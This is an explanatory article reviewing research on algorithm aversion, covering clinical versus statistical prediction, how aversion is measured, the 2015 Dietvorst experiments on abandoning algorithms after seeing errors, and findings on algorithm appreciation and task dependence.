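# Algorithm aversion and the demand to override algorithms that perform better

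## What is algorithm aversion and how is it measured?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a forecasting or decision algorithm in favour of a human who does worse. An algorithm here is any fixed, evidence-based procedure that turns data into a forecast or a decision, from a sum of two test scores to a modern AI model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a university admissions officer who wants to admit the applicants who will do best. She can read every file and judge for herself how each applicant will do, or she can use the records of past students to work out a formula that combines grades, test scores and other data, and admit the applicants with the highest totals. If the formula forecasts better and she still relies on her own judgement, she is showing algorithm aversion, and she will turn away some applicants who would have done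 better than some she admits.

### People and formulas compared

Psychologists have compared people's forecasts with those made by rules since the 1920s. They call it clinical prediction when a person uses judgment to combine the facts, and statistical or mechanical prediction when a rule combines them, so that the same facts always yield the same forecast. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of, from 1928, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favored success on parole for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the successes and much worse at identifying the failures, and they left many cases undecided.

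By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinicians in every one. (Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but its figures turned out to be inflated.) A fair share of the comparisons were ties, although later writers often say that the formulas won them all.

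Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that his department's faculty rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original scores correlated .19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression, which picks the weights that best fit past data, reached .38 using three facts: an entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When Dawes instead put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to .48.

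The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the students, so the Oregon case alone is weak evidence, but a study at Illinois found the same pattern. In it, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated .33 with the actual grades on average, compared with .60 for a formula that weighted all ten equally, and none of the 80 did better than the formula.

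Dawes argues that a crude sum can do well because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at adding it up. Suppose one applicant has an examination score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the examination and between 3.0 and 4.0 in grades. If the bottom of each range counts as 0 and the top as 1, the first applicant gets 0.83 plus 0.30, or 1.13, and the second gets 0.60 plus 0.70, or 1.30. This takes seconds on paper, but few people reading a file do anything like it, and what they do instead varies from file to file. The same pattern appeared in a study of Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then gave each an overall severity rating. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features coded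 by the same doctors did.

The largest of the older summaries is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies. It covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, though, mechanical prediction did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. In an earlier summary of the same material, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 8 that favoured the clinicians and 64 rough ties. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct forecasts. They would also choose the formula where the two tied, because it usually costs less, and they point out that the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the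 studies.

These comparisons, the historical basis of the subject, mostly set regressions, tallies and actuarial tables against clinicians, counsellors and parole boards. They give good reason to expect a formula to do at least as well as professionals at forecasting behaviour from facts that can be coded. How a current AI model compares with a current professional on a particular task has to be measured separately.

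The formulas did not replace human judgment. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a linear formula to select applicants, and all four used it only for a first screening and left the final choice to people. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis but dropped it because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had ever beaten it. One dean replied that "twice nothing is nothing" when he heard that the formula's correlation with later ratings was about .4 and the committee's was about .2.

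### A strict and a loose sense

Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense used here unless otherwise noted, means choosing a human forecaster or decision-maker over an algorithm that performs better. Many writers use the term more loosely for any preference for humans over algorithms. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines it as a reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations, without mentioning their quality. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish three cases. Avoiding the algorithm looks like a serious mistake when it performs better than people, and may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which performs better. When people perform better, "aversion" is an odd term because they are right to avoid the algorithm.

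Evidence of aversion in one sense does not establish aversion in the other. If 70 of 100 patients tell a pollster that they would rather have a doctor than a program read their scan, those 70 are averse in the loose sense. The poll does not show whether they would switch if they learned that the program misses fewer tumours, and if they would, they are not averse in the strict sense. An admissions officer who rejects a better formula because she overestimates her own ability to judge talent is averse in the strict sense. But she may trust the formula over any of her colleagues, in which case she has no general preference for humans.

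Whether a choice counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense depends on how well the algorithm actually performs, which the person choosing may not know. An officer who rejects a better formula without having seen its record gets worse results, but her choice is hardly unreasonable.

### How researchers measure it

The most direct test of algorithm aversion in the strict sense is a paid, all-or-nothing choice. Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants a dollar for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentiles of a student's true standing. Before the forecasts began, each participant had to choose whether a model or a human forecaster would determine the payment for all ten. Because the researchers know how accurate both are, they can calculate the average cost of refusing the model. For example, if the model is within five percentiles on four of ten forecasts and the human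 on three, that cost is a dollar. An algorithm's take-up is the share of participants who choose it when they are free to refuse it.

Participants who choose their own forecasts over the model's may do so because they want to do the forecasting. That wish can't explain why they would choose a stranger's forecasts over the model's, since they don't make the forecasts in either case. Both versions record only which option a participant chose, so someone who was almost indifferent looks the same as someone who would never use the model. Neither version lets participants follow the model for most applicants and depart from it for a few, as a sensible officer might want to do.

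Another approach is to give people the algorithm's output as advice and see how far they move. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the officer expects an applicant to finish at the 60th percentile of the class, the formula puts the applicant at the 80th, and she settles on the 65th. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the formula's estimate, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. For weights between 0 and 1, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues describe the revised judgement in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* as a weighted average of the prior judgement and the advice.

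The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and when the two are close, a trivial change in the estimate produces a large weight. Averages can also mislead. If half the people in a group ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean weight is 0.5, the same as when everyone moves halfway toward the advice.

A low weight on an algorithm's advice does not by itself show algorithm aversion, because people also discount advice from other people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice of advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% for neutral advisors and 48% for good ones. Researchers therefore have to give two groups identical advice, tell one group that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from an algorithm, and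 compare the weights. If people give more weight to the advice labelled as an algorithm's, the result is called algorithm appreciation. They may still give the algorithm too little weight. For example, they might give a weight of 0.35 to a person's advice and 0.45 to an algorithm's when 0.8 would have produced the most accurate estimates. This measure also cannot detect an unwillingness to give up the final decision, because the participant always makes it.

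Delegation experiments test whether participants will hand over the power to make a decision, usually before seeing what the other party will do. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ask whether distrust of algorithms stems from a more basic discomfort with giving up authority. An experiment that offers only an algorithm as the delegate cannot answer this question, because people who distrust algorithms and people who dislike delegating would both refuse. The experiment also needs a human delegate, preferably one as accurate as the algorithm.

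Researchers can measure how strongly people feel about ceding control to an algorithm by offering them money to do it. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, uses a menu that varies the payment. If the officer refuses to cede control for one or two dollars but agrees for three, her price is roughly three dollars. This is more precise than a yes-or-no answer, but the price combines her beliefs about performance with everything else that affects her choice. If she thinks her own decisions would earn her two dollars more than the algorithm's, that belief accounts for two of the three dollars, and only one reflects everything else. Researchers can't separate these amounts without also measuring her beliefs.

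Finally, researchers ask people about hypothetical cases. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, surveyed consumers on whether they would want a human or an algorithm to settle a matter affecting their own welfare, and varied the stakes and which of the two was more accurate, faster or cheaper. Researchers can use surveys to study decisions that they can't stage in a laboratory, such as bail or surgery. But the answers have no consequences for respondents, who can state a principle they would abandon if their money or health depended on it. If the question leaves out accuracy, respondents make their own guess, and their answers measure algorithm aversion only in the loose sense.

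Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for all these kinds of studies. When Dietvorst and colleagues introduced it, the earlier work they cited included studies of stated preferences for human forecasts, the weight people give to advice, and harsh judgements of professionals who consult an algorithm. These all differ from people turning down a better forecaster at their own expense.

### What a refusal may express

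The officer might reject the formula because she believes it forecasts worse than she does. She might accept that it forecasts better but dislike having a machine decide, perhaps on moral grounds; Sunstein and Gaffe note that some people feel a human being, whoever it is, ought to decide who gets bail or asylum. Or she might want to make the decision herself. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion that comes from beliefs about ability from aversion that comes from preferences. This distinction is useful, but it groups dislike of machines with the wish to decide personally, since both are preferences, and the two have quite different implications.

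Researchers can distinguish these motives by changing what they offer the officer. If she rejects the formula because she doubts its accuracy, a convincing record of its accuracy should change her mind. If it doesn't, they can offer her a colleague who forecasts exactly as well as the formula. She will accept the colleague if she dislikes machines, but not if she wants to decide personally. However, the officer may distrust the record or think that this year's applicants are different. Her refusal would then look like a preference but still reflect a belief about the formula's accuracy.

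A person may want to decide because she believes she will get better results that way, in which case control has instrumental value to her. Control has intrinsic value if she values it beyond any difference in expected results. Suppose the officer earns $10 if the student she admits does well. The formula picks a successful student 60% of the time, which is worth $6 on average, and she does so 50% of the time, which is worth $5. If she wrongly believes that her own rate is 70%, she expects $7 from deciding herself, so she places an instrumental value of $1 on control. She loses $1 on average by deciding herself because her belief is mistaken, and she may place no intrinsic value on control.

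If she knows both rates and still decides for herself, she is knowingly giving up a dollar. She could be doing so because she values control for its own sake, or equally because she wants to avoid using a machine. Replacing the formula with a colleague who has the same 60% record helps separate these explanations. If she still gives up the dollar, the intrinsic value of control becomes the better explanation, and economists call the sacrifice a control premium.

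Even then, Sunstein and Gaffe observe, a pure desire to choose is hard in practice to distinguish from a desire to learn or to take responsibility for the outcome, good or bad. Learning is the clearest complication, because an officer who expects practice to sharpen her judgement is accepting worse results now for better ones later, which gives choosing an instrumental value. Sunstein and Gaffe also point out that some people find choosing stressful and prefer to avoid it. For a retiree who dreads managing his savings, control has a negative intrinsic value, and he may gladly hand the job to an automated adviser. If an experiment finds an average value near zero, the participants may have been indifferent, or some may have been willing to pay to decide and others to pay to avoid deciding.

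## Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes?

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people turn against algorithms because they see them make mistakes. They imagine a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. If the detour was her own idea, she will probably think little of it, but if her GPS suggested it, she may stop trusting the GPS. To test whether people give up more quickly on an algorithm than on a person, they ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants.

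### The five experiments

In Study 1, 361 people at a laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had used the same eight facts to build a sophisticated statistical model from the records of hundreds of students.

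The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The "human" group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true percentile after each one. The "model" group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true percentiles. The "model-and-human" group made forecasts and saw how both they and the model had done. The control group skipped this stage.

Every participant then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten paid rounds, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Participants made their own forecasts in every round whichever they chose, so the choice determined only which forecasts counted toward their pay.

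Study 4 repeated Study 1, except that participants chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger, rather than on themselves. The researchers matched each of 354 new participants with someone from Study 1 and showed them what that person had seen and done. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment rule.

Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, with 410 and 1,036 participants recruited online. Participants forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers in 2011. They saw five facts about the state, including its population rank and number of major airports. After ten practice forecasts, which the control group skipped, they made one paid forecast. It earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

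The model forecast more accurately than the participants in every study. In the admissions task, its forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the true results, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the participants. The participants' average absolute error (the average distance between forecast and true result) was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions studies and 90–97% larger in the airline studies.

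| Study | Rival to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in take-up among those who saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (admissions) | Participant | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | About 40 points |
| 2 (admissions) | Participant | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | No comparison group |
| 3a (airlines) | Participant | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | About 13 points |
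| 3b (airlines) | Participant | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | About 16 points |
| 4 (admissions) | Another person | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | About 24 points |

The errors are from the paid rounds. The last column compares participants who saw both forecasters with those who never saw the model perform. Its figures are approximate, calculated from the published significance tests.

### How many people chose the model

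Most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it. In an online review of the paper, Daniel Kluver puts the share who chose the model at around 60–70% in these groups and 20–40% among people who had seen its forecasts. These rough ranges don't show that the drop was more than twice as large in Study 1 as in either airline study, which used a different task. Seeing the human forecaster perform did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human, although the human made larger mistakes than the model.

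People who saw both forecasters had the best evidence, yet they were among those least likely to choose the model. Across the five studies, 83% of them (610 of 741) had seen it win. More than nine in ten saw this in the airline studies, but only 61 of 90 did in Study 1, because luck can easily decide who comes out ahead over 15 forecasts of something so hard to predict. Some people in Study 1 therefore had a fair reason to choose their own forecasts.

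To deal with this, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison using only those who had seen the model outperform the human. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, these participants were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In Study 3a the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). Because similar earlier experiments had also produced some weaker results, the researchers ran Study 3b, an exact repeat of 3a with two and a half times as many people. The effect was significant in 3b and roughly the same modest size as in 3a.

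Study 2 showed that the payment rule matters too. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast earned a dollar for falling within 20 percentiles of the truth than when it had to fall within five, or when pay depended on average error. The easier target left confidence in the model about where it was but raised participants' confidence in themselves, from 2.67 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. (The difference between the 20-percentile and five-percentile rules was only borderline significant on its own.)

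Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger in Study 4 than over themselves in Study 1. The task and the forecasts were the same, so the difference suggests that part of the resistance in Study 1 came from people's attachment to their own forecasts, although comparing separate experiments requires some caution. Attachment can't explain all of the resistance, because seeing the model perform also made people less willing to bet on it in Study 4.

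Every participant who watched the model saw it make mistakes, and the experiments compared them with participants who hadn't watched it. They therefore can't separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of watching the model at all. The stakes were also low. Choosing themselves over the model cost participants an average of 40 cents in Study 1 and 17 to 20 cents in the airline studies. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would presumably stay with the model if its advantage were big enough. They also accept that errors can't be the only cause of aversion, since many participants rejected a model they had never seen make a mistake.

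### Confidence in the model and in the human

After making their choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had practised without seeing the model, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four studies that had a control group, seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it. Seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

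Study 4, the exception, is the only study in which the human was someone other than the participant. Confidence in this stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who had watched only the stranger, and confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among people who had watched only the model. These two falls are much closer in size than those in Study 1, so some of people's apparent leniency towards human error may be leniency towards their own errors.

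The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the fall in take-up in all four studies, and confidence in the human did not. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have rated the model lower to fit their choice.

Confidence alone doesn't explain people's choices. People who had seen the model perform were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Most individuals who rated the two equally also chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People seem to have needed clearly more confidence in the model than in the human before they would use it.

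In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model's forecasts would be within five percentiles of the actual result 47% of the time and that their own would be 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses each would have earned, the actual figures were about 18% and 14%. Participants who had watched only the model gave it a lower estimate of 28%, which was still far too high. Their loss of confidence was therefore largely a correction of an inflated opinion, but it was a mistake to switch to a worse forecaster.

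That mistake is easy to understand among people who had watched only the model. They had learned that the task was harder for the model than they had thought, but they hadn't tested their own ability. They estimated their own success rate at 33%, higher than their estimate for the model. The mistake is harder to explain among people who had seen both the model's performance and their own. On average, they correctly rated the model higher, at 37% compared with 32% for themselves, but most of them still bet on themselves.

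A desire for perfect forecasts does not explain the aversion either. People who wanted forecasts that were exactly right might choose a human who was worse on average but more likely to be exactly right. But participants in the airline studies believed the model was more likely to be exactly right. Among the people in Study 3b who believed this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

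In every study except Study 1, participants also compared the model with humans on particular skills. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and, in the admissions task, at spotting exceptions and underrated candidates. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that if people assume an algorithm applies a fixed rule, an error shows that the rule is bad, whereas a person who errs may do better next time. In the experiments, there was little reason to expect such improvement, because participants received no feedback to learn from during the paid rounds.

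Two later papers give the idea some support. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five experiments, with 1,167 participants and real payments, in which people used an algorithm more when a label described it as "learning". Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* that people's preference for humans over AI shrank when both had improved over time. Neither paper measures how people respond to one particular mistake, but both suggest that people hold an algorithm's record against it less when they think it will improve.

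### Longer experience

Dietvorst and colleagues gave people 10 or 15 practice rounds and then one binding choice, but most people who use an algorithm at work can change their minds every day. Filiz, Judek and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021). They asked 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, to forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. In each round a student could make the forecast or leave it to an algorithm, and a correct forecast earned 50 cents either way.

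The price depended on four published factors and a random shock. The factors alone never moved it by more than €10, while the shock was zero 40% of the time and otherwise moved the price up or down by €10, €20 or €30. A shock against the trend set by the factors was enough to reverse it, and this happened 30% of the time. The algorithm calculated the trend, so it was right 70% of the time, and nobody could reliably do better. Guessing was right about half the time. The students knew the formula, the odds of each shock and the algorithm's 70% success rate, and the researchers tested their understanding before the first round.

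Even so, only 28% of the students used the algorithm in the first round, and the average over the first five rounds was 25%. It rose to 42% in rounds six to ten and 46% in the next five, then levelled off at around half after about the twentieth round, with 51% in the last five rounds. The students refused the algorithm in 54% of all decisions. Each time they guessed instead, they gave up 10 cents on average, which comes to a little over €2 per student out of the €14 they could have expected by always delegating.

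These students used the algorithm more over time even as they saw it make mistakes (an algorithm that is right 70% of the time will be wrong in about 12 rounds out of 40). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing errors drives people away. One likely reason for the increase is the feedback after every round, which showed students their earnings next to what they would have earned by delegating every time, so they could see how many euros they lost by guessing. However, no group went without feedback, and tiredness or habit may also have played a part. Even after the increase, the students were still far from delegating in every round.

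Initial acceptance also differed. In the 2015 experiments, around 60–70% of people accepted a model they had not seen perform, knowing only that it was sophisticated. In Wolfsburg, where students knew from the outset that the algorithm would be wrong three times in ten, 28% accepted it. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but this is what we would expect if much of the early enthusiasm in 2015 came from overestimating the model.

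Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf used their payment menu to test how people respond to learning how an algorithm has performed. The information made participants more willing to rely on the algorithm when doing so cost more than relying on their own assessment, but they still used it less than its accuracy warranted. As in Wolfsburg, there was aversion, but knowledge of the algorithm's performance reduced it.

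Some evidence points the other way. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, a conference poster, reported that prior experience lowered trust in decision aids. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, participants estimated the proportions of colours in a display, received a recommendation and could then revise their estimate. When the recommendations became less accurate, participants gave them much less weight, and when accuracy recovered, the weight recovered only partly. A period of worse advice can evidently cause a lasting drop in reliance, even if a consistent mix of good and bad advice does not.

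### Do people judge machines' errors more harshly?

The 2015 experiments compared reactions to a human and an algorithm with different forecasting records. Some later experiments gave both the same record and varied only whether the forecaster was labeled a human or an algorithm.

*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* reports an experiment close to this design. Participants decided round by round whether to invest with a human or an algorithmic fund manager, and the two managers produced almost identical sequences of returns. The average rate of investment was about the same for both, but most participants favored one or the other. Of 103 participants, 45 invested less often with the algorithm, 46 more often and 12 equally often.

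In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them, and they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager after mistakes. They switched to the better-performing algorithm more slowly than they should have, but Germann and Merkle attribute this to difficulty telling skill from luck. Investment returns are so noisy that one bad period is weak evidence about a manager's skill, and people may already know this about funds but not about admissions formulas.

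Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond right after an otherwise good adviser gives bad advice. They found no algorithm aversion at that point in a forecasting task, and their estimates suggested that people came to favour the algorithm's advice over time. With only 87 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

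In a larger test, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successful and failed predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. They had registered their plan in advance, which limited their room to pick favourable analyses afterwards. A higher past success rate raised participants' expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human. If people learned more from a machine's failures than from a person's, the AI's record should have changed their expectations more than the human's did, not less.

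People do hold errors against human experts. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants trusted a human adviser less after the adviser made mistakes, and were less willing to use the adviser again. It made no significant difference whether an AI assistant stepped in on its own initiative, reacted or did nothing.

Work on current AI systems also gives little reason to expect a uniform backlash after mistakes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, clinicians rated AI recommendations on 21 written cases. They trusted the incorrect recommendations much less than the correct ones, even before learning which were which. Trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly steady over the other, so the drop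 seems to depend on which errors people see and when. *The guarded engagement loop* adds that someone who gets a poor answer from a language model can change how they use it and try again, an option the 2015 participants did not have.

### Error as such, machine error or unexpected error

People do not seem to abandon a forecaster simply because it makes mistakes. The students in Wolfsburg adopted an algorithm that was wrong in three rounds out of ten, and in the 2015 experiments people were not significantly less likely to bet on the human forecaster after seeing that forecaster miss. A more plausible explanation, and the one Dietvorst and colleagues give for their own results, is that people tolerate errors less from machines than from humans. But experiments that gave humans and machines equal records have tended not to support this. Study 4 gives it only modest support, since people lost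 only slightly more confidence in the model than in a stranger.

How much trust an AI loses after a mistake depends on what its stated confidence led people to expect. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI that reported how confident it was in each answer. The researchers fitted a learning model to the participants' behaviour, in which a higher learning rate means that a single outcome changes trust more. When the AI was overconfident, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, so wrong answers lowered trust more than right answers raised it. When the AI was underconfident, the pattern reversed, with a rate of 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one.

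People may not see a bad result as an error if they can attribute it to chance. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people could delegate choices between lotteries. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff, and winning nothing did not make them more likely to stop using it. Winning nothing did make people more likely to abandon an algorithm that tried to infer what they would have chosen themselves. Someone who understands the first algorithm's rule can see that it made the right choice and the result was bad luck, but with the second it is harder to tell bad luck from a bad guess.

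The 2015 airline data complicate the answer, because the model beat expectations on one measure and fell short on another. The control group in Study 3b expected it to miss by 5.1 ranks on average, and it missed by 4.3. But they also expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. People who had watched it perform estimated about 15 exact hits. They also put its average error at around 6 ranks, worse than both the actual figure and the control group's estimate, even though they had just seen it do better. The small number of exact hits seems to have lowered their opinion of the whole performance.

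They had also overrated themselves. The control group expected to place about 17 states exactly right, the practice group expected about 8, and the true figure was 2. People's estimates of themselves fell proportionally as much as their estimates of the model, but only the model lost users. Expectations can account for much of the lost confidence, but they don't explain why so many people who rated the two forecasters equally, or even rated the model higher, still bet on the human.

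## Do people prefer humans to algorithms in general?

The 2015 experiments tested how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes, though many writers cite them as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Most participants who had not seen the model perform were willing to bet on it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that, before any feedback, people give advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

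### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues measured how much weight participants gave to advice. The researchers gave everyone the same number but told some that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the number was the average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

In the first experiment, people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph. He weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought other people had. Participants also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when forecasting where songwould rank on the Billboard chart and when predicting how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date.

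| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight (students) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the student experiment, 39 of another 52 people chose the algorithm over another participant as their adviser. In the first experiment, older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones, and people who were better with numbers relied on it more.

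These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most recruited through a mailing list on judgment and decision-making. The researchers had a chance to win a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that participants would give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than the human advice. Senior researchers and graduate students made the same mistake.

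### Betting on oneself, and the behaviour of professionals

The effect shrank when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline forecasting task from the 2015 experiments, without practice or feedback. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

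Confidence in the model was almost the same in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72). But participants rated their own forecasts at 2.86 and another participant's at only 2.53, so thinking themselves better forecasters than other participants probably explains some of the drop. It may not explain all of it, because on average the people who could bet on themselves still rated the model well above themselves. Wanting to do the forecasting themselves would also cause a drop, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

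The third of participants who bet on themselves probably showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because in 2015, participants' errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. So there was a good deal of strict aversion even in an experiment known for the opposite result, although these participants had no record of the model's performance to judge it by.

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again relied more on advice from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on advice from either source, and among participants told that their advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

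This looks more like resistance to advice than resistance to machines, so if an organisation's experts ignore its forecasting model, replacing the model with a human adviser wouldn't help. The accuracy result is also fragile, because it rests on three events and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance to sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions were imposed in the last days of 2016. The professionals also differed from the public in more than expertise, as 67 of the 70 were men.

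### How both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict the 2015 results. In both sets of experiments, people who hadn't seen how the algorithm performed either favoured it or were roughly indifferent. The 2015 participants turned against it after watching it perform, but Logg and colleagues never showed anyone how the algorithm had done.

The two measures also ask for different things. Suppose the admissions officer gives a formula's advice a weight of 0.45 and a colleague's a weight of 0.30. She trusts the formula more than the colleague, which is algorithm appreciation. But her own first impression still counts for 0.55 of her final forecast when she uses the formula, so if she had to choose between the formula's forecast and hers, she might well choose hers. She could show appreciation in one experiment and aversion in the other without changing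 her mind about anything. (Most participants in the airline experiment did choose the model over themselves, but they had not yet made an estimate that they would have to give up.)

People can also favour an algorithm's advice and still use it far too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people where the advice came from. The human advice was the guess of one person picked at random from 314, while the algorithm drew on the guesses of all 314. The best weight for a single stranger's guess is about 0.5. Logg and colleagues put the best weight for the algorithm at 1, because an average of hundreds of guesses is much more reliable than one person's. Participants gave the stranger's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, which fell short of the best weights by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

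### Objective and subjective tasks

People's preferences also depend on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) compared objective tasks, which people see as matters of measurable fact, with subjective tasks, which they see as matters of opinion or intuition. The paper includes four laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000.

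One field study used four Facebook ads offering financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues report in *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of the research, that 1.8% of people clicked on the ad for a human financial adviser and 1.6% on the ad for an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the ad for a human and 0.5% on the ad for an algorithm. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people were more likely to click on an ad for algorithmic dating advice when it also said that objective data was the best way to choose whom to date. Clicks are real behaviour, but they show only that people were curious, not that they would follow the advice. People also had no record of either adviser's success to compare.

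Another study suggests that people avoid algorithms on subjective tasks because they doubt that machines have the right abilities. Participants predicted the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Their reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 when the researchers said that share prices depended on objective indicators, and 0.22 when they said that prices depended on feelings and intuition. But the averages were nearly equal (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can compose music, make art and recognise emotions. If people just disliked machines, the description should not have mattered so much.

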